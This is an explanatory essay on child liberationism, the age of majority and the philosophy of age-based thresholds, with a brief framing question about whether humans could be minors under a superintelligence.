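# Child liberation, the age of majority, and whether humans could be minors under a superintelligence

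## What is a minor, and why is the status disputed?

A minor is a person below the age of majority, the age at which the law begins to treat a person as an adult for most purposes. In most countries it is 18. Minors have fewer liberties than adults and more protection. Philosophers disagree about whether young people should have this status and, if so, what justifies it.

Two people in England, one aged 17 years and 11 months and the other 18 years and one month, have different legal rights because only the younger one is a minor. Only the older one can vote in a general election, stand for Parliament, serve as a councillor or mayor, or get a tattoo, according to Coram Children's Legal Centre (2025), a legal charity for young people. The older one can also buy cigarettes and can marry, which nobody under 18 can legally do in England or Wales, according to Citizens Advice's *Young people and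 family*. Both can join the armed forces, but the younger one needs a parent's consent, according to an article on the voting age by the House of Lords Library, the research service of the upper house of the British Parliament.

The younger one has some protections that the older one has lost. A council can take a person into care, with a court order, only if they are under 18. Under the United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989), which almost every country has ratified, though the United States has not, states must protect children from violence, neglect and exploitation by their carers, and must make a child's best interests "a primary consideration" in official decisions. Some help continues after 18. English councils still advise young people who have left care, and must financially support some of those in higher education up to the age of 24. But for most purposes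 the change happens all at once. In a month the younger person will turn 18 and gain the older one's legal status, without passing a test or applying.

Minority also ends for everyone who lives long enough, unlike some other restrictions based on date of birth. The NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco* explains that from 1 January 2027, British shops may not sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, even once they are over 18. The law will therefore treat someone born in December 2008 and someone born in February 2009 differently for the rest of their lives.

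The age of majority has changed within living memory. In English law, the *Family Law Reform Act 1969* lowered it from 21 to 18, and everyone aged 18, 19 or 20 came of age on the day the change took effect. The *Age of Majority (Scotland) Act 1969* made the same change in Scots law, and applied the new age to the words "minor", "minority" and "under age" unless a text showed some other meaning.

Parts of the bundle can also change separately. Sixteen-year-olds already vote in Scottish and Welsh devolved and local elections, and the UK Government's *Votes at 16* (2026) describes a bill that would extend this to every election in the country. In the House of Lords, the Conservative peer Lord Udny-Lister objected that people of 16 and 17 would be able to vote but not to stand, as Llewelyn reported in *UK Government accused of gerrymandering over plans to lower voting age*. But sitting in a legislature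 plausibly requires more of a person than choosing who sits there, and it makes sense to grant rights in stages when the choices involved call for different levels of understanding and independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children’s Rights* adds that the stages should come in a sensible order, so a state should not let a young person choose to die in its army while denying the same person the right to refuse medical treatment. Unicef, the UN children's agency, does not support a general lowering of ages on the strength of votes at 16, since many of the other thresholds exist to keep children safe.

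### Liberty rights and welfare rights

Liberty rights are rights to make one's own choices about matters such as voting, work, religion and where to live. Welfare rights protect interests such as health and safety, whatever the holder chooses. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg sorted rights by who holds them. Only adults hold A-rights, only children hold C-rights, and both hold A-C-rights. On the common view, most liberty rights are A-rights and most welfare rights are A-C-rights.

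Hardly anybody disputes that children should have the protection. Some philosophers deny that children have rights at all, but they do so because of their theory of what a right is. On the will theory, to hold a right is to control another person's duty, by insisting on it or waiving it. A baby can do neither, and so has no rights. On the rival interest theory, a right protects an interest important enough to put others under a duty, and a baby clearly has such interests. Neil MacCormick, who defended the interest theory, thought the case of children was enough to refute the will theory. A will theorist can reply that adults have a duty to look after children even if the children hold no matching right, or that the matching right belongs to an adult well placed to enforce it.

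The dispute over minor status is therefore about liberty rights. Child liberationism, which John Holt and Richard Farson argued for in the 1970s, is the view that children should have the same rights as adults, including the right to run their own lives. The dispute is hard to settle because the same rule often both restricts and protects. A law that stops a 17-year-old from signing a binding contract prevents good bargains as well as bad ones. Such restrictions can also lead young people to do what their guardians want without a direct order. Franklin-Hall (2013) points out in *On Becoming an Adult* that adolescents who may not keep their own home remain under adult supervision, and that limits on their work and contracts strengthen their guardians' economic hold over them.

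The UN Convention includes both kinds of right. Article 1 defines a child as "every human being below the age of eighteen years", unless majority comes earlier under the law that applies to the child. Most of the treaty concerns protection and provision, but it also recognises some liberties, including freedom of expression, conscience and association. On conscience, it respects the role of parents in giving direction in a way that fits the child's "evolving capacities". Article 12 gives any child able to form views the right to express them on all matters that affect him or her, and decision-makers must give those views due weight according to the child's age and maturity. This is a right to be heard but not to decide, so a court can weigh a 17-year-old's opinion with great care and still rule the other way. Liberationists want the 17-year-old to have the last word, as adults do in ordinary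 private matters.

### Paternalism and competence

Paternalism means interfering with a person's choices for that person's own good. In a standard example from John Stuart Mill, a bystander sees a man about to step onto a bridge that is going to collapse, and grabs him. If the man did not know about the danger, the bystander has hardly gone against his will, because he had no wish to fall into the river. If he knew and wanted to cross anyway, holding him back is the kind of paternalism that liberals usually reject between adults but accept toward children.

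Some restrictions on minors are not paternalistic, or not mainly so. A vote affects everyone who lives under the result, so barring 17-year-olds from voting has to be justified by some claim about how well they would vote or by the interests of other people, not only by their own good.

Competence is the ability to understand options and their consequences, and to choose and act on that understanding, well enough for the decision in question. A child may therefore be competent to pick a hobby but not to refuse an operation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists abilities that it says children generally lack. Some are cognitive (taking in information in an orderly way, forming stable beliefs, grasping what a choice will lead to) and some concern the will (keeping to consistent desires, choosing independently). An adult can briefly lose such abilities through illness or distress and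 remain an adult in law, whereas minority applies even when the minor is at their most competent.

Mill justifies paternalism toward people who lack competence by its results. Adults know their own goals and circumstances better than outsiders do, and they gain from exercising their own judgement, so interfering with them usually does more harm than good. Children have less experience and weaker powers of reasoning, so they stand to benefit from interference. But many adults are also poor judges of their own good, and Mill's reasoning would justify more interference with them than most liberals accept. Many philosophers therefore add that respecting other adults means deferring to their authority over their own lives, even when they choose badly. If that is right, minors lack both the chance to make certain choices and the standing to have their choices settle the matter.

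### The standard view

The most common justification for this lesser standing, which Franklin-Hall calls the standard view, is that age matters only because it tracks the growth of competence. Its classic source is John Locke's *Of Paternal Power*, a chapter of his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). Locke was writing against Robert Filmer, who had traced the absolute power of kings to the power of fathers. Locke claimed that all people are naturally free and equal, so he needed to explain why everyone starts life under someone else's authority. Children, he wrote, are not born in a full state of equality, "though they are born to it".

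For Locke, to be free is to act on one's own will within the bounds of a law, and nobody can be under a law that he has no means of knowing. Natural law binds everyone but can be known only through reason. A small child cannot yet reason, so he cannot know the law's bounds or keep within them, and whoever understands for him "must will for him too". The parents' authority ends when the child gains the use of reason. This is the basis for the chapter's best-known line, "we are born free, as we are born rational". Locke means that we cannot exercise either capacity at birth, and that we become able to exercise our freedom as we gain the use of reason with age.

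English law in Locke's day supposed that a person was able to know the law at 21, "and in some cases sooner". Locke treats this age as a presumption that the person can reason well enough to be free, so changing it to 18 would not change his principle. Someone who never gains the use of reason never becomes free in his sense and stays under the care of others at any age. Locke also holds that parents may direct and discipline a child to fit the child for life, but that this does not give them absolute dominion. Even an infant king with unlimited power, he observes, would have to obey his mother, his nurse and his tutors, and nobody would think he had lost his crown by it.

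The contemporary philosopher David Archard, whom Franklin-Hall quotes, writes that denying children rights merely because they are younger would be as arbitrary and wrong as denying rights to people who are shorter than average, have fewer hairs or speak at a lower pitch. Only "an alleged correlation between age and some relevant competence" could save the practice from that charge, if anything does. The case for minority therefore depends on a claim about how people develop, and evidence can count against it. On this view, a birthday is an easily checked but imperfect proxy for competence that spares the state from examining anyone.

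Liberationists can accept nearly all of this. Howard Cohen, one of their main philosophers, agreed that the question depends on capacity but disputed whether children and adults differ in the way the law assumes. Much of the argument between liberationists and their critics therefore takes the standard view for granted. Franklin-Hall disputes the view itself. He thinks that even when two people have the same abilities, stricter paternalism toward one can be right because that person is at the beginning of life and the other is in the middle.

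### Three questions that often run together

- Do children differ from adults in some way that bears on their rights?
- Does age track that difference closely enough to serve as a sign of it?
- Is one status for everybody under the line, with no look at the individual, a fair response to the difference?

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. A four-year-old and a forty-year-old clearly differ in ways that matter, but that is no evidence about a 17-year-old. How well age tracks competence is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between age groups. Franklin-Hall finds the standard view convincing for younger children but doubtful for those between about 14 and 18, because abilities vary so widely among adolescents and among adults. Even if age tracks competence well, an age limit may still be unfair. Suppose that 95 in 100 people under 18 lacked the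 competence for some decision and that everyone over 18 had it. A limit of 18 would sort people very well, but five in every hundred minors would still lose a liberty because of a shortcoming they did not have. Whether the state owes those five anything is a moral question that further study of the other 95 cannot answer. The same question arises for any status-based minority, meaning a lesser standing assigned to everyone in a class without assessing each member.

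Political argument tends to move between the three. In the 2024 British election campaign Keir Starmer, soon to be prime minister, defended votes at 16 by saying that people who can work, pay tax and serve in the forces ought to be able to vote. This appeal to fairness leaves open whether 16-year-olds choose as well as older voters. Ten years earlier the political scientist Andrew Russell found such appeals less persuasive than they were in 1969, because the ages for leaving full-time education and buying tobacco had since risen to 18. Both men were comparing legal ages, and neither argument, as the House of Lords Library reports it, depends on what a typical 16-year-old can do.

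The same three questions can be asked about any group that someone more capable proposes to look after. A superintelligence would be an AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every field; none exists yet. If a large enough gap in competence were all it took to make someone a minor, adults might be to such a system roughly what children now are to adults. The question of whether the arguments about children would apply to all humans comes last, because the answer depends on which of those arguments hold up for children.

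## What rights did Holt, Farson and Cohen want for children?

John Holt, Richard Farson and Howard Cohen each wrote a book arguing for child liberationism. Holt, who had taught English, French and mathematics in Boston schools, published *Escape from Childhood* in 1974. Farson, an American psychologist, published *Birthrights* the same year, and Cohen, a philosopher, published *Equal Rights for Children* in 1980. They wanted much the same rights for children, but their reasons differed more. Some of those reasons hold up even if children should not have all those rights.

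### Holt's gates in the garden wall

Holt put his proposal briefly in a magazine article, *Free the Children; They Need Room to Grow* (1974). Older people, he wrote, see a child as "a mixture of expensive nuisance, slave and superpet", and he thought that living in this position eventually harms most young people more than it helps them. He wanted eleven rights to be open to anyone, of any age, who chose to use them:

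1. equal treatment by the law, meaning no worse than an adult would get
2. voting and taking part in politics
3. legal responsibility for one's own life and acts
4. paid work
5. privacy
6. financial independence, including owning property, borrowing and signing contracts
7. directing one's own education
8. travelling, and living away from home or setting up a new one
9. any minimum income that the state guarantees to adults
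10. forming family-like ties outside the family by mutual consent, including choosing guardians other than one's parents
11. doing, in general, whatever an adult may legally do

The last item covers nearly all the others. Several of the rights would also bring obligations. For example, a 12-year-old who could sign contracts could rent a flat, but would then owe the rent.

Children would not have to use any of these rights. Holt wrote that people who believe in childhood as it is now think of it as a walled garden that shelters the small and weak until they can cope outside. He accepted that some children experience it that way, and he did not want to destroy the garden or drive them out. But he believed that most young people come to feel it as a prison, and at younger and younger ages. He wanted to put gates in the wall, so that they could leave and "for a while try living in a larger space".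 The words "for a while" suggest that they could come back.

Holt thought that childhood lasted too long and ended too abruptly. In families he knew well, children who had lived happily with their parents for years suddenly could not bear them, and they broke the tie because they had no way to loosen it gradually. He also thought that modern children were unusually isolated. Parents had always given orders, he said, but children once grew up among many adults and now had almost no contact with any except their parents. He wanted to let them build extended families of their own. In *Do Children still need to Escape Childhood?*, a reassessment of Holt's book, the children's rights scholar Byrne (2016) explains that a child would still depend on an adult, but would choose this "secondary guardian". Both would have to agree to the arrangement, and either could end it without giving a reason.

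Other reformers asked for less. Foster, in *A "Bill of Rights" for Children*, wanted children to be able to leave the parent-child relationship once it had broken down, but he also gave them a right to parental discipline and a duty to honour their father and mother. Holt would have let children leave a home that was merely confining, even if the relationship had not broken down.

According to Byrne, he expected the young to gain these rights through a long series of statutes and court decisions, many of them dealing with a single right. In the article he guessed that adults would let 14-year-olds drive before letting them vote, and let them vote before letting them marry or manage their own sex lives. He thought a country with mass unemployment would not let children compete for jobs, so it would first have to deal with severe poverty, as he believed Sweden and Denmark had. He also thought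 no society would treat the young equally while it denied equal treatment to women or racial minorities.

These were predictions about what adults would accept. Holt went much further in saying what children were entitled to. He wrote that a six-year-old who wants to vote should be able to, though he doubted that many would want to. He would have replaced the minimum driving age with a test of skill and knowledge. But he allowed that there was a case for making people below a certain age show that they understood a contract or debt before taking it on. Byrne rightly finds this inconsistent, because if serious consequences justify checking a young person's understanding of a loan, they could justify the same check for other serious decisions.

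Holt's case does not depend on children being wise. In *More Choice, Less Fear*, an interview that Block, Richter and colleagues conducted during the 1972 presidential campaign, he said he was not romantic about children. He listed ignorance, inexperience, self-centredness and a poor sense of time among the handicaps he wanted to help them grow out of. He also thought society makes these handicaps worse by treating the young as incompetent.

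### Helpers and the right to escape

Holt distrusted anyone who makes a career of helping people who have not asked for help. He argued that such helpers tend to see the people in their care as unable to manage without them, and that treating people this way convinces them it is true. The helper "creates the helplessness he needs". Holt thought helpers see a refusal first as ingratitude or a foolish mistake, and later as a crime. He thought parents also have something to lose when children become independent, because a child gives them someone to boss, to help and to love.

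The word "superpet" covers the affectionate side of this. In the interview, Holt described a 13-year-old girl who was talking seriously about something important to her. Her mother, whom he considered one of the best parents he had ever known, was overcome with tenderness at how much she had grown. The girl saw the look on her mother's face and stopped talking, deeply offended that her mother was now looking at a cute child instead of listening to what she thought. Block and colleagues had objected that they found their own children cute and meant it as a compliment. Holt replied that adults use children's cuteness to make themselves feel good, and that children learn to use it to get things out of adults.

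Holt gave compulsory schooling as one example of help that people are not allowed to refuse. In a passage that Byrne quotes, Holt called making a child attend for about six hours a day, 180 days a year, for some ten years "such a gross violation of civil liberties that few adults would stand for it". He thought adults were in danger too. He feared a state run by professional helpers with unlimited power to do whatever they considered good for people, and he pointed to the Soviet practice of putting dissidents in mental hospitals.

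Holt concluded from all this that nobody can guarantee that compulsory helpers will be kind, competent and unselfish, so people must be able to decide whether to accept help, from whom, and for how long. He wrote that the only adequate protection against abused authority was "to give the victim the right to escape it".

That is too strong, because a right to escape is useless to a baby and of little use to a seven-year-old who does not realise that what happens at home is wrong. They depend on a teacher, a doctor or a neighbour to notice. Holt might reply that this only brings in more helpers, who also need watching, but for a baby there is no alternative. His argument works much better for a 15-year-old who knows what is wrong at home but, without a right to leave, must first persuade an official who may side with the parents. A right to leave would also give the parents a reason to behave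 better beforehand.

### Farson's right to self-determination

Farson based his case on the right to self-determination. He called it the only issue and wrote that it "is at the heart of children's liberation", as quoted in the 2024 book chapter *Children's Rights: Liberationist and Standard Liberal Approaches*. He argued that children should decide the matters that affect them most directly, and that all their other rights depend on this one. Those other rights are largely the ones Holt wanted, including the rights to work, vote, control their own learning and choose where and with whom to live. The Youth Rights Blog, whose author wants to revive the movement, praises Farson for treating the family, compulsory education, legal age limits and the juvenile courts both as separate problems and as parts of one system. Farson wrote that this system kept the young "incapacitated, oppressed, and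 abused".

Because Farson's central demand was self-determination, a reform counted as liberation for him only if it let children decide for themselves. A kinder school with better teachers would improve a pupil's life, but it would not meet that demand if the pupil still had to attend. But a child who freely chose to keep living at home, go to school and obey their parents would have everything he was asking for.

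Farson also asked how anyone could know whether children benefit from freedom when adults had never let them try it. This is a fair challenge to people who are sure children would not benefit, but it does not show that they would. If nobody knows, it is more sensible to try small freedoms first, where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, than to grant every adult right at once.

Infants pose a difficulty for the view that every child has a right to self-determination. Farson seems to accept that very young infants lack the relevant abilities, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but he insists that all children should have rights. He argued that people shouldn't lose a right because they can't exercise it, and that society should take more care over the rights of people too weak to use them. Adults in a coma, for example, keep their right to decide about their own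 lives. But relatives can try to follow the opinions a comatose adult used to hold, whereas a baby has never had any, so whoever chooses for a baby has to go by the baby's interests. A right to self-determination therefore gives a newborn much the same protection as a welfare right, and only starts to make a difference once the child can express a choice that adults might overrule.

### Cohen's double standard

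Cohen argued that the law judges adults and children by different standards. It presumes that adults can run their own lives, and usually lets them continue even when they do it badly, but it presumes that children cannot and for most purposes gives them no way to prove otherwise. A man of 45 who gambles away his wages every month may still sign contracts, while a careful 16-year-old may not. Cohen argued that if poor judgement justifies taking away a person's liberty, it should do so at any age. He proposed that children who lacked an ability they needed could borrow it from advisers, much as adults rely on lawyers and doctors.

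Cohen's most concrete example was the American juvenile court, which tried young people separately from adults. In *Rights in Court* (1980), a chapter of his book, he granted that these courts seemed to favour the child, because their declared aim was not to punish. But because the court claimed to be the child's caretaker, the child lost the constitutional protections an adult defendant would have had. Delinquency was defined so vaguely that much depended on the judge's personal view, and the court did not have to keep a transcript. Its authority rested on the doctrine that the state may act as a parent, though no child could see the judge as a mother or father. A child locked in a "youth home" experienced it as punishment whatever the court called it. Cohen wanted to abolish separate courts and give young defendants transcripts, fixed sentences and the other procedural protections of adults.

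Even so, he did not want children imprisoned alongside adult offenders. This exception is sensible, and it suggests that equal respect for children does not always require identical treatment.

Critics pressed Cohen hardest on the youngest children. *In Search of a Theory of Juvenile Rights* (1983), a Canadian dissertation, says that he "seems to ignore" the large differences between adults and very young children. The 2024 chapter reports a more general objection from Archard. Liberationists argue that children are more competent than adults assume, but it does not follow that all children should have all adult rights. If a 14-year-old should vote because she is competent, then a toddler's lack of competence is a reason to withhold the vote.

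The chapter accepts this objection but still defends Cohen's complaint about the double standard. One can ask the same question of everybody, whether their condition justifies a restriction, and still get different answers for different people. The state would then owe a competent 15-year-old the same kind of justification that it owes an adult. This is weaker than what the three liberationists wanted, but it would still change a great deal, since the law now makes the 15-year-old wait until a set age.

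An equal standard would also have to apply to protection. Holt would let children leave the protected garden of childhood, but the chapter points out that a strictly equal rule would also let adults into it, free of their adult responsibilities. Children who left could lose protection they now have. American law entitles a child to support from both parents, and a 1981 review of Cohen's book, *Howard Cohen, Equal Rights for Children*, argued that equal rights would weaken the parents' duty to pay, at least when a child chose to live apart from them. Under Holt's plan, young people would receive any income that the state guaranteed to adults. That would help only where the state guaranteed one, and Holt told his interviewers that a guaranteed income seemed a "necessary precondition" of what he wanted for children.

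### Firestone and the movements of the time

Shulamith Firestone, a radical feminist, attacked childhood in *The Dialectic of Sex* (1970), four years before Holt and Farson published their books. Her chapter "Down With Childhood" brought the oppression of children into the feminist critique of patriarchy, according to the Sydney Review of Books. She described a long historical process that pushed children further out of the society they would one day have to function in, as the New Statesman (2014) summarises it. In a passage reproduced by QuoteWise, she wrote that "Childhood is hell" and that children live with constant shame about their dependence. She did not think that ignorance of the adult world made them happy.

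Firestone drew on the French historian Philippe Ariès, who claimed that medieval society had no idea of childhood. Sam Leith (2024), literary editor of *The Spectator* and a fierce critic of child liberation, says historians have largely discredited this claim, but he accepts that ideas of childhood change over time. That is enough to show that modern childhood is not inevitable, though not that the alternatives were better. Holt himself said he did not object to modern childhood merely because it was new.

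Firestone also cited working street children, who look after themselves in cities, as evidence that children are more capable than adults think. They probably are, at least in the skills needed to live on the street. But a child who has learned to survive without protection may still be much worse off for lacking it.

The women's and civil rights movements inspired some American children to organise against their own treatment, as Full Stop recounts. The liberationists argued in similar terms, and women had also been told that others should decide for them, for their own good. The philosopher Onora O'Neill replied that childhood, unlike the lasting oppression of a group, is a stage everybody passes through, and that adults who deny children rights may still think it their duty to see that they grow up. *The Rights of Children in America*, an article written for the International Year of the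 Child in 1979, counted the liberationists as one of four schools of thought in a wider campaign, alongside those focused on children's needs, fair legal procedure and the welfare of families.

### Real and rhetorical liberationists

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes real liberationists from rhetorical ones. Real liberationists believe children are the equals of adults and should have the same rights. Rhetorical liberationists do not believe this, but think demanding equal rights is the best way to draw attention to how badly adults treat children and to get children treated better.

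Holt seems to be a real liberationist, because a campaigner who only wanted to shock adults into behaving better would probably not have explained how a six-year-old might vote. The philosopher Laura Purdy argues that eight-year-olds in charge of their own work, relationships and health would probably suffer for it, and that toddlers who chose all their own meals could do lasting damage to their health. If she is right, this is a serious problem for real liberationism, but a rhetorical liberationist could agree with her completely and keep campaigning.

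Byrne defends Holt partly by pointing out that much of what he said has since become ordinary. Holt treated children as having rights long before the UN Convention, and his demand that they have a say in political decisions overlaps with the right to be heard in Article 12. This is a better defence of his influence than of his proposal, because he wanted children to have a vote as well as a hearing. Byrne also criticises him for treating adulthood as the ideal state, when adults face constraints of their own, and for giving up on improving childhood itself.

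### Work, sex and exploitation by adults

Purdy's eight-year-old might come to harm through bad choices. Critics of child liberation also worry that adults would benefit from those choices, most clearly in work and sex.

Leith was responding to news of a book by the philosopher Lorna Finlayson. The Bookseller's *Allen Lane signs Lorna Finlayson's case for child liberation* had announced that she would argue that children are an oppressed group, and would ask why they can work in some jobs and not others. Leith replied that societies had already tried letting children work as adults do. Daniel Defoe, touring Norfolk in the early eighteenth century, noted with approval that children of four or five could earn their own bread. In 1818 the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge attacked the idea that child workers who lived with their parents were "free labour", and said that a truly free contract would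 have come close to suicide on one side and manslaughter on the other. An Act of 1819 kept children under nine out of the cotton mills and limited the hours of older ones. On this history, reformers spent two centuries removing a freedom that liberationists want to restore.

Holt did not take the danger seriously enough. Byrne reports that Holt thought the exploitation of working children "unlikely" and considered the chance to earn money more important than missed schooling. But his supporters can fairly say that the mill children never had the rights he proposed. They could not refuse the work, leave home or live on a state income, so they worked under orders or out of need. Coleridge made a similar point when he denied that their labour was free. Holt also expected children's work to come only after a country had dealt with severe poverty.

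This reply would be stronger if Holt had insisted on that condition, but after describing the kind of humane country in which his changes could happen, he added that they might happen in other countries too. In a poor family, a legal right to work could easily become pressure to work, and a child might not feel able to refuse, even with a legal right to. Liberationists could support rules that protect workers of every age, such as a minimum wage that nobody can sign away, but a nine-year-old earning a fair wage would still be missing school.

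Pressure can come from ambition as well as poverty. A former child prodigy who spent years giving paid talks, including a famous one at the age of 12 about what adults can learn from children, reviewed Lane-McKinley (2025), *Solidarity with Children*, for Blind Field (2025). The book is sympathetic to child liberation. The reviewer still wants children to have more autonomy, but warns that arguments about how capable they are often free them "not to flourish but to work".

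The claim to sexual freedom is the hardest part of Holt's book to defend. He thought that people should control their own sex lives "regardless of age". Critics answer that adults can use their greater experience, money and authority to get a child to agree to sex. If the law accepted that agreement, it would give abusers a defence. Byrne calls Holt's discussion naive because it doesn't distinguish young children from adolescents or take account of this difference in power. Leith adds that organisations of adults who wanted sex with children, including Britain's Paedophile Information Exchange, attached themselves to the liberation movements of the late twentieth century and were keen to talk about children's sexual rights. He does not accuse Finlayson of sharing their aims. These groups' support for the view doesn't prove it wrong, but it is good evidence that some adults would exploit the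 right if children had it.

Holt's replies are weak here. He thought parents could still set rules in their own home, and a child who disliked the rules could find other guardians or live independently. But a child who left home at the urging of an abuser would be more exposed to abuse, and Byrne points out that choosing new guardians also carries risks. Holt could more plausibly reply that abuse also happens within families, and that children who cannot leave are at the mercy of their abusers.

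That supports a right to leave, but not a right to consent to sex with adults. An age of consent mainly restricts adults. It stops them from relying on a child's agreement, and it does not require punishing the child. A state could let a 15-year-old move out of an abusive home and give them the honest sex education that both Holt and Byrne want, while still prosecuting any adult who had sex with them.

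## Is a line drawn at a birthday arbitrary?

An age of consent, like an age of majority, draws a sharp line across a gradual change. Critics often call such lines arbitrary, but they may mean any of four things:

- Adults and children do not differ in the relevant ability at all.
- Any line separates people who hardly differ.
- The line is at the wrong age.
- Age is only a sign of ability, so the line wrongs the people it misclassifies.

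A person can accept one of these charges and reject the others. Someone who campaigns for votes at 16, for example, thinks 18 is the wrong age but still wants a line.

### Adults and children with the same abilities

Cohen denied that there is a real division of ability between adults and children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to defend this view. The first sets a very low standard for choosing. If choosing only means expressing a preference, small children can do it as well as adults. But an animal that leaves one feeding bowl for another also chooses in this sense, and nobody would give it the right to sign contracts. The second sets the standard so high that adults fail along with children, because no adult fully understands every option, has perfectly consistent beliefs and desires, or thinks independently of everyone around them.

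Neither defence works, because most decisions require an intermediate level of understanding. A borrower has to know that she must repay the loan with interest and what could happen if she doesn't, but not how the bank sets its rates. Nearly all adults can understand that much and no four-year-old can, so there is a difference between them.

The charge of arbitrariness is harder to dismiss for adolescents. Franklin-Hall argues that any standard strict enough to exclude most of them would also exclude many adults, who take irrational risks and act on their passions too. Most adolescents would meet a standard that nearly all adults can meet. Robert Noggle, a philosopher whom Franklin-Hall discusses, requires only that a person can act for moral reasons without the prospect of direct reward or punishment, which psychopaths can't do but most 15-year-olds easily can.

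Philosophers call this kind of reasoning an argument from marginal cases. It is best known from the debate about animals, where Peter Singer used it. Whatever ability people cite to explain why humans have a higher moral status than animals, some humans lack it. Likewise, whatever ability people cite to explain why adults have more rights than children, some 16-year-olds have it and some adults don't.

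The argument shows that if competence is what earns someone a right, then being over 18 cannot be the reason they have it, even if the two groups differ on average. A state could respond by giving the right to competent 16-year-olds or by taking it away from incompetent adults. It could also admit that its line sorts people imperfectly and defend it on other grounds, such as convenience.

The argument's strength also depends on how many people are marginal cases. The psychologist David Moshman, whom Franklin-Hall quotes, concluded from the research that people's thinking varies enormously after the age of 12 and that age explains surprisingly little of the variation. If he is right, a large share of people aged 14 to 18 have abilities like those of many adults and are not marginal cases.

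### People on either side of the line

Someone a month short of 18 hardly differs from someone a month past it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that any threshold will separate cases that are nearly alike. Under a speed limit of 30 miles an hour, a driver doing 29 is about as dangerous as one doing 31, but driving past a school at 60 is still far more dangerous than driving past it at 20. In the same way, a line at 18 marks a real difference even though people just on either side of it are alike.

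The political philosopher Cook (2013) argues in *Against a Minimum Voting Age* that political maturity has no definite threshold, so no age can reliably stand in for it. His argument uses the sorites paradox. A million grains of wheat make a heap, and taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but if we repeat that step often enough, we end up calling a single grain a heap. Similarly, if an 18-year-old is politically mature, then so is someone a day younger, and someone a day younger than that, until we have to call a one-year-old mature.

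The philosopher Matthew Clayton accepted that maturity is vague but still defended a minimum voting age, using an example from Warren Quinn. A man wears a device that causes pain, with a dial that goes from 0 to 1,000. Each time he turns the dial up a notch, he receives $10,000 and his pain increases by too little to notice. He can never turn it back down. Each turn looks worth taking, but by the end he has $10 million and is in agony. He would do better to choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it. Clayton thinks a country that lowered its voting age one day at a time would fall into the same trap. Each step would let in a few more competent young people and make elections imperceptibly worse, and eventually toddlers would be voting. He concludes that the country should pick a reasonable age and keep it.

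Cook replies that the comparison fails because political maturity, unlike dollars, doesn't come in exact amounts. But legislators don't need exact amounts to see that 17-year-olds are on the whole much more mature than seven-year-olds. Because maturity is vague, several age limits may be equally defensible, and the law has to pick one, much as it has to pick which side of the road people drive on, but a limit of 17 is still better than a limit of two.

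Cook's stronger objection is that people disagree about what political maturity is. Any definition precise enough to measure would have to include contested views about what a good voter knows and values, so many reasonable citizens could reject it. He would drop the age limit and ask voters only for basic literacy and independence. The objection is weaker against age limits for activities like driving, where people largely agree on what counts as doing them badly.

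### Choosing between 17 and 18

Several ages may be defensible for the vote. Crooked Timber's *Should children have the right to vote?* (2006) defends an age limit. It treats 11 as too young and 25 as too old, and accepts either 16 or 18.

Better evidence about young people would help to choose between such ages, but it could not settle the matter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 700 of 1,000 people aged 17 are competent to exercise some right, and 740 of 1,000 people aged 18. A line at 18 would exclude the 700 competent 17-year-olds, and moving it to 17 would also admit the 300 who are not competent.

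| | Line at 17 | Line at 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Competent people wrongly excluded | 0 | 700 |
| Incompetent people wrongly admitted | 560 | 260 |

Raising the line from 17 to 18 prevents 300 wrongful admissions but adds 700 wrongful exclusions. So 18 is the better line only if a wrongful admission is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a wrongful exclusion (700 divided by 300). The figures don't measure how bad each error is, so two people who agree on every number could still want different lines if one worries more about the harm that bad choices do and the other about denying liberty to people who could use it well.

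The same calculation applies to the next birthday. If a wrongful admission is more than about 2.8 times as bad as a wrongful exclusion (740 divided by 260), then 18 is also too young, and the right should begin at 19 or later. As long as competence keeps rising with age, 18 is the best line only for someone whose ratio falls between 2.3 and 2.8. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the appropriate ratios for voting, drinking and signing contracts all fell within that narrow range.

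A very cautious person might put the ratio at 10, and should then want about 91% of an age group to be competent before anyone in it has the right. If no age group reached 91%, they would have to take the right away from adults too, or admit that they weigh errors about the young differently. This is a numerical version of Cohen's complaint about the double standard.

At the opposite extreme, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, as quoted by Franklin-Hall, would prefer that ten men ruin themselves rather than that one unjustly lose his liberty. His ratio, applied to age groups, would give everyone in a group the right once more than about one in 11 of them was competent. Dworkin was thinking of people who harm only themselves, so his ratio would not suit a right such as driving, which can also harm others. But Franklin-Hall uses his remark to question a common defence of the present line, which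 is that the law is conscientiously conservative and waits until even the slowest normal developers have the minimum ability. Liberals, meaning people who give great weight to individual liberty, usually say that whoever wants to interfere with an adult must prove the need for it. Franklin-Hall asks why adolescents should have to prove that interference is unnecessary.

One answer is that the excluded adolescent loses only a year or two. But waiting may not prevent much harm either. If the 17-year-olds in the example develop as the year above them did, only 40 of the 300 incompetent ones will become competent by 18. The other 260 will get the right at 18 while still incompetent, so the line only delays their wrongful admission by a year.

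### Different ages for different rights

How bad each error is depends on the right, which is a reason to set different ages even for decisions that need the same level of understanding. The most important factors are who suffers when someone chooses badly, how serious the harm is, and whether anyone can undo it. For example, a bad driver can kill a stranger, while a teenager who wastes her wages loses a month's pay.

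Cook argues that letting incompetent people vote does little harm. He relies on the Condorcet jury theorem. Under this theorem, if each member of a large group votes independently and is more likely than not to choose the better of two options, the majority is very likely to choose it. Cook and the theorists he draws on claim that less able voters do no damage as long as the average voter still does better than chance. On that view the ratio for voting is low, so the voting age should be low. The argument is weaker if children simply copy their parents, because that gives their parents extra votes. But even then, the harm is small compared with that of a fatal crash.

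The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005) that states may not execute people for crimes they committed before they were 18. This line protects young people, and setting it too low is much worse than setting it too high, because the state could then irreversibly kill someone whose immaturity should have spared them. A line that is too high spares a mature 17-year-old's life, but the state can still take away some of their most basic liberties. The Court admitted that a line at 18 is open to the usual objections to categorical rules, but kept it because society draws the line there for many purposes. Custom is a weak reason for choosing 18 over 19, but the difference in harm between the two errors is a strong reason for setting the line high.

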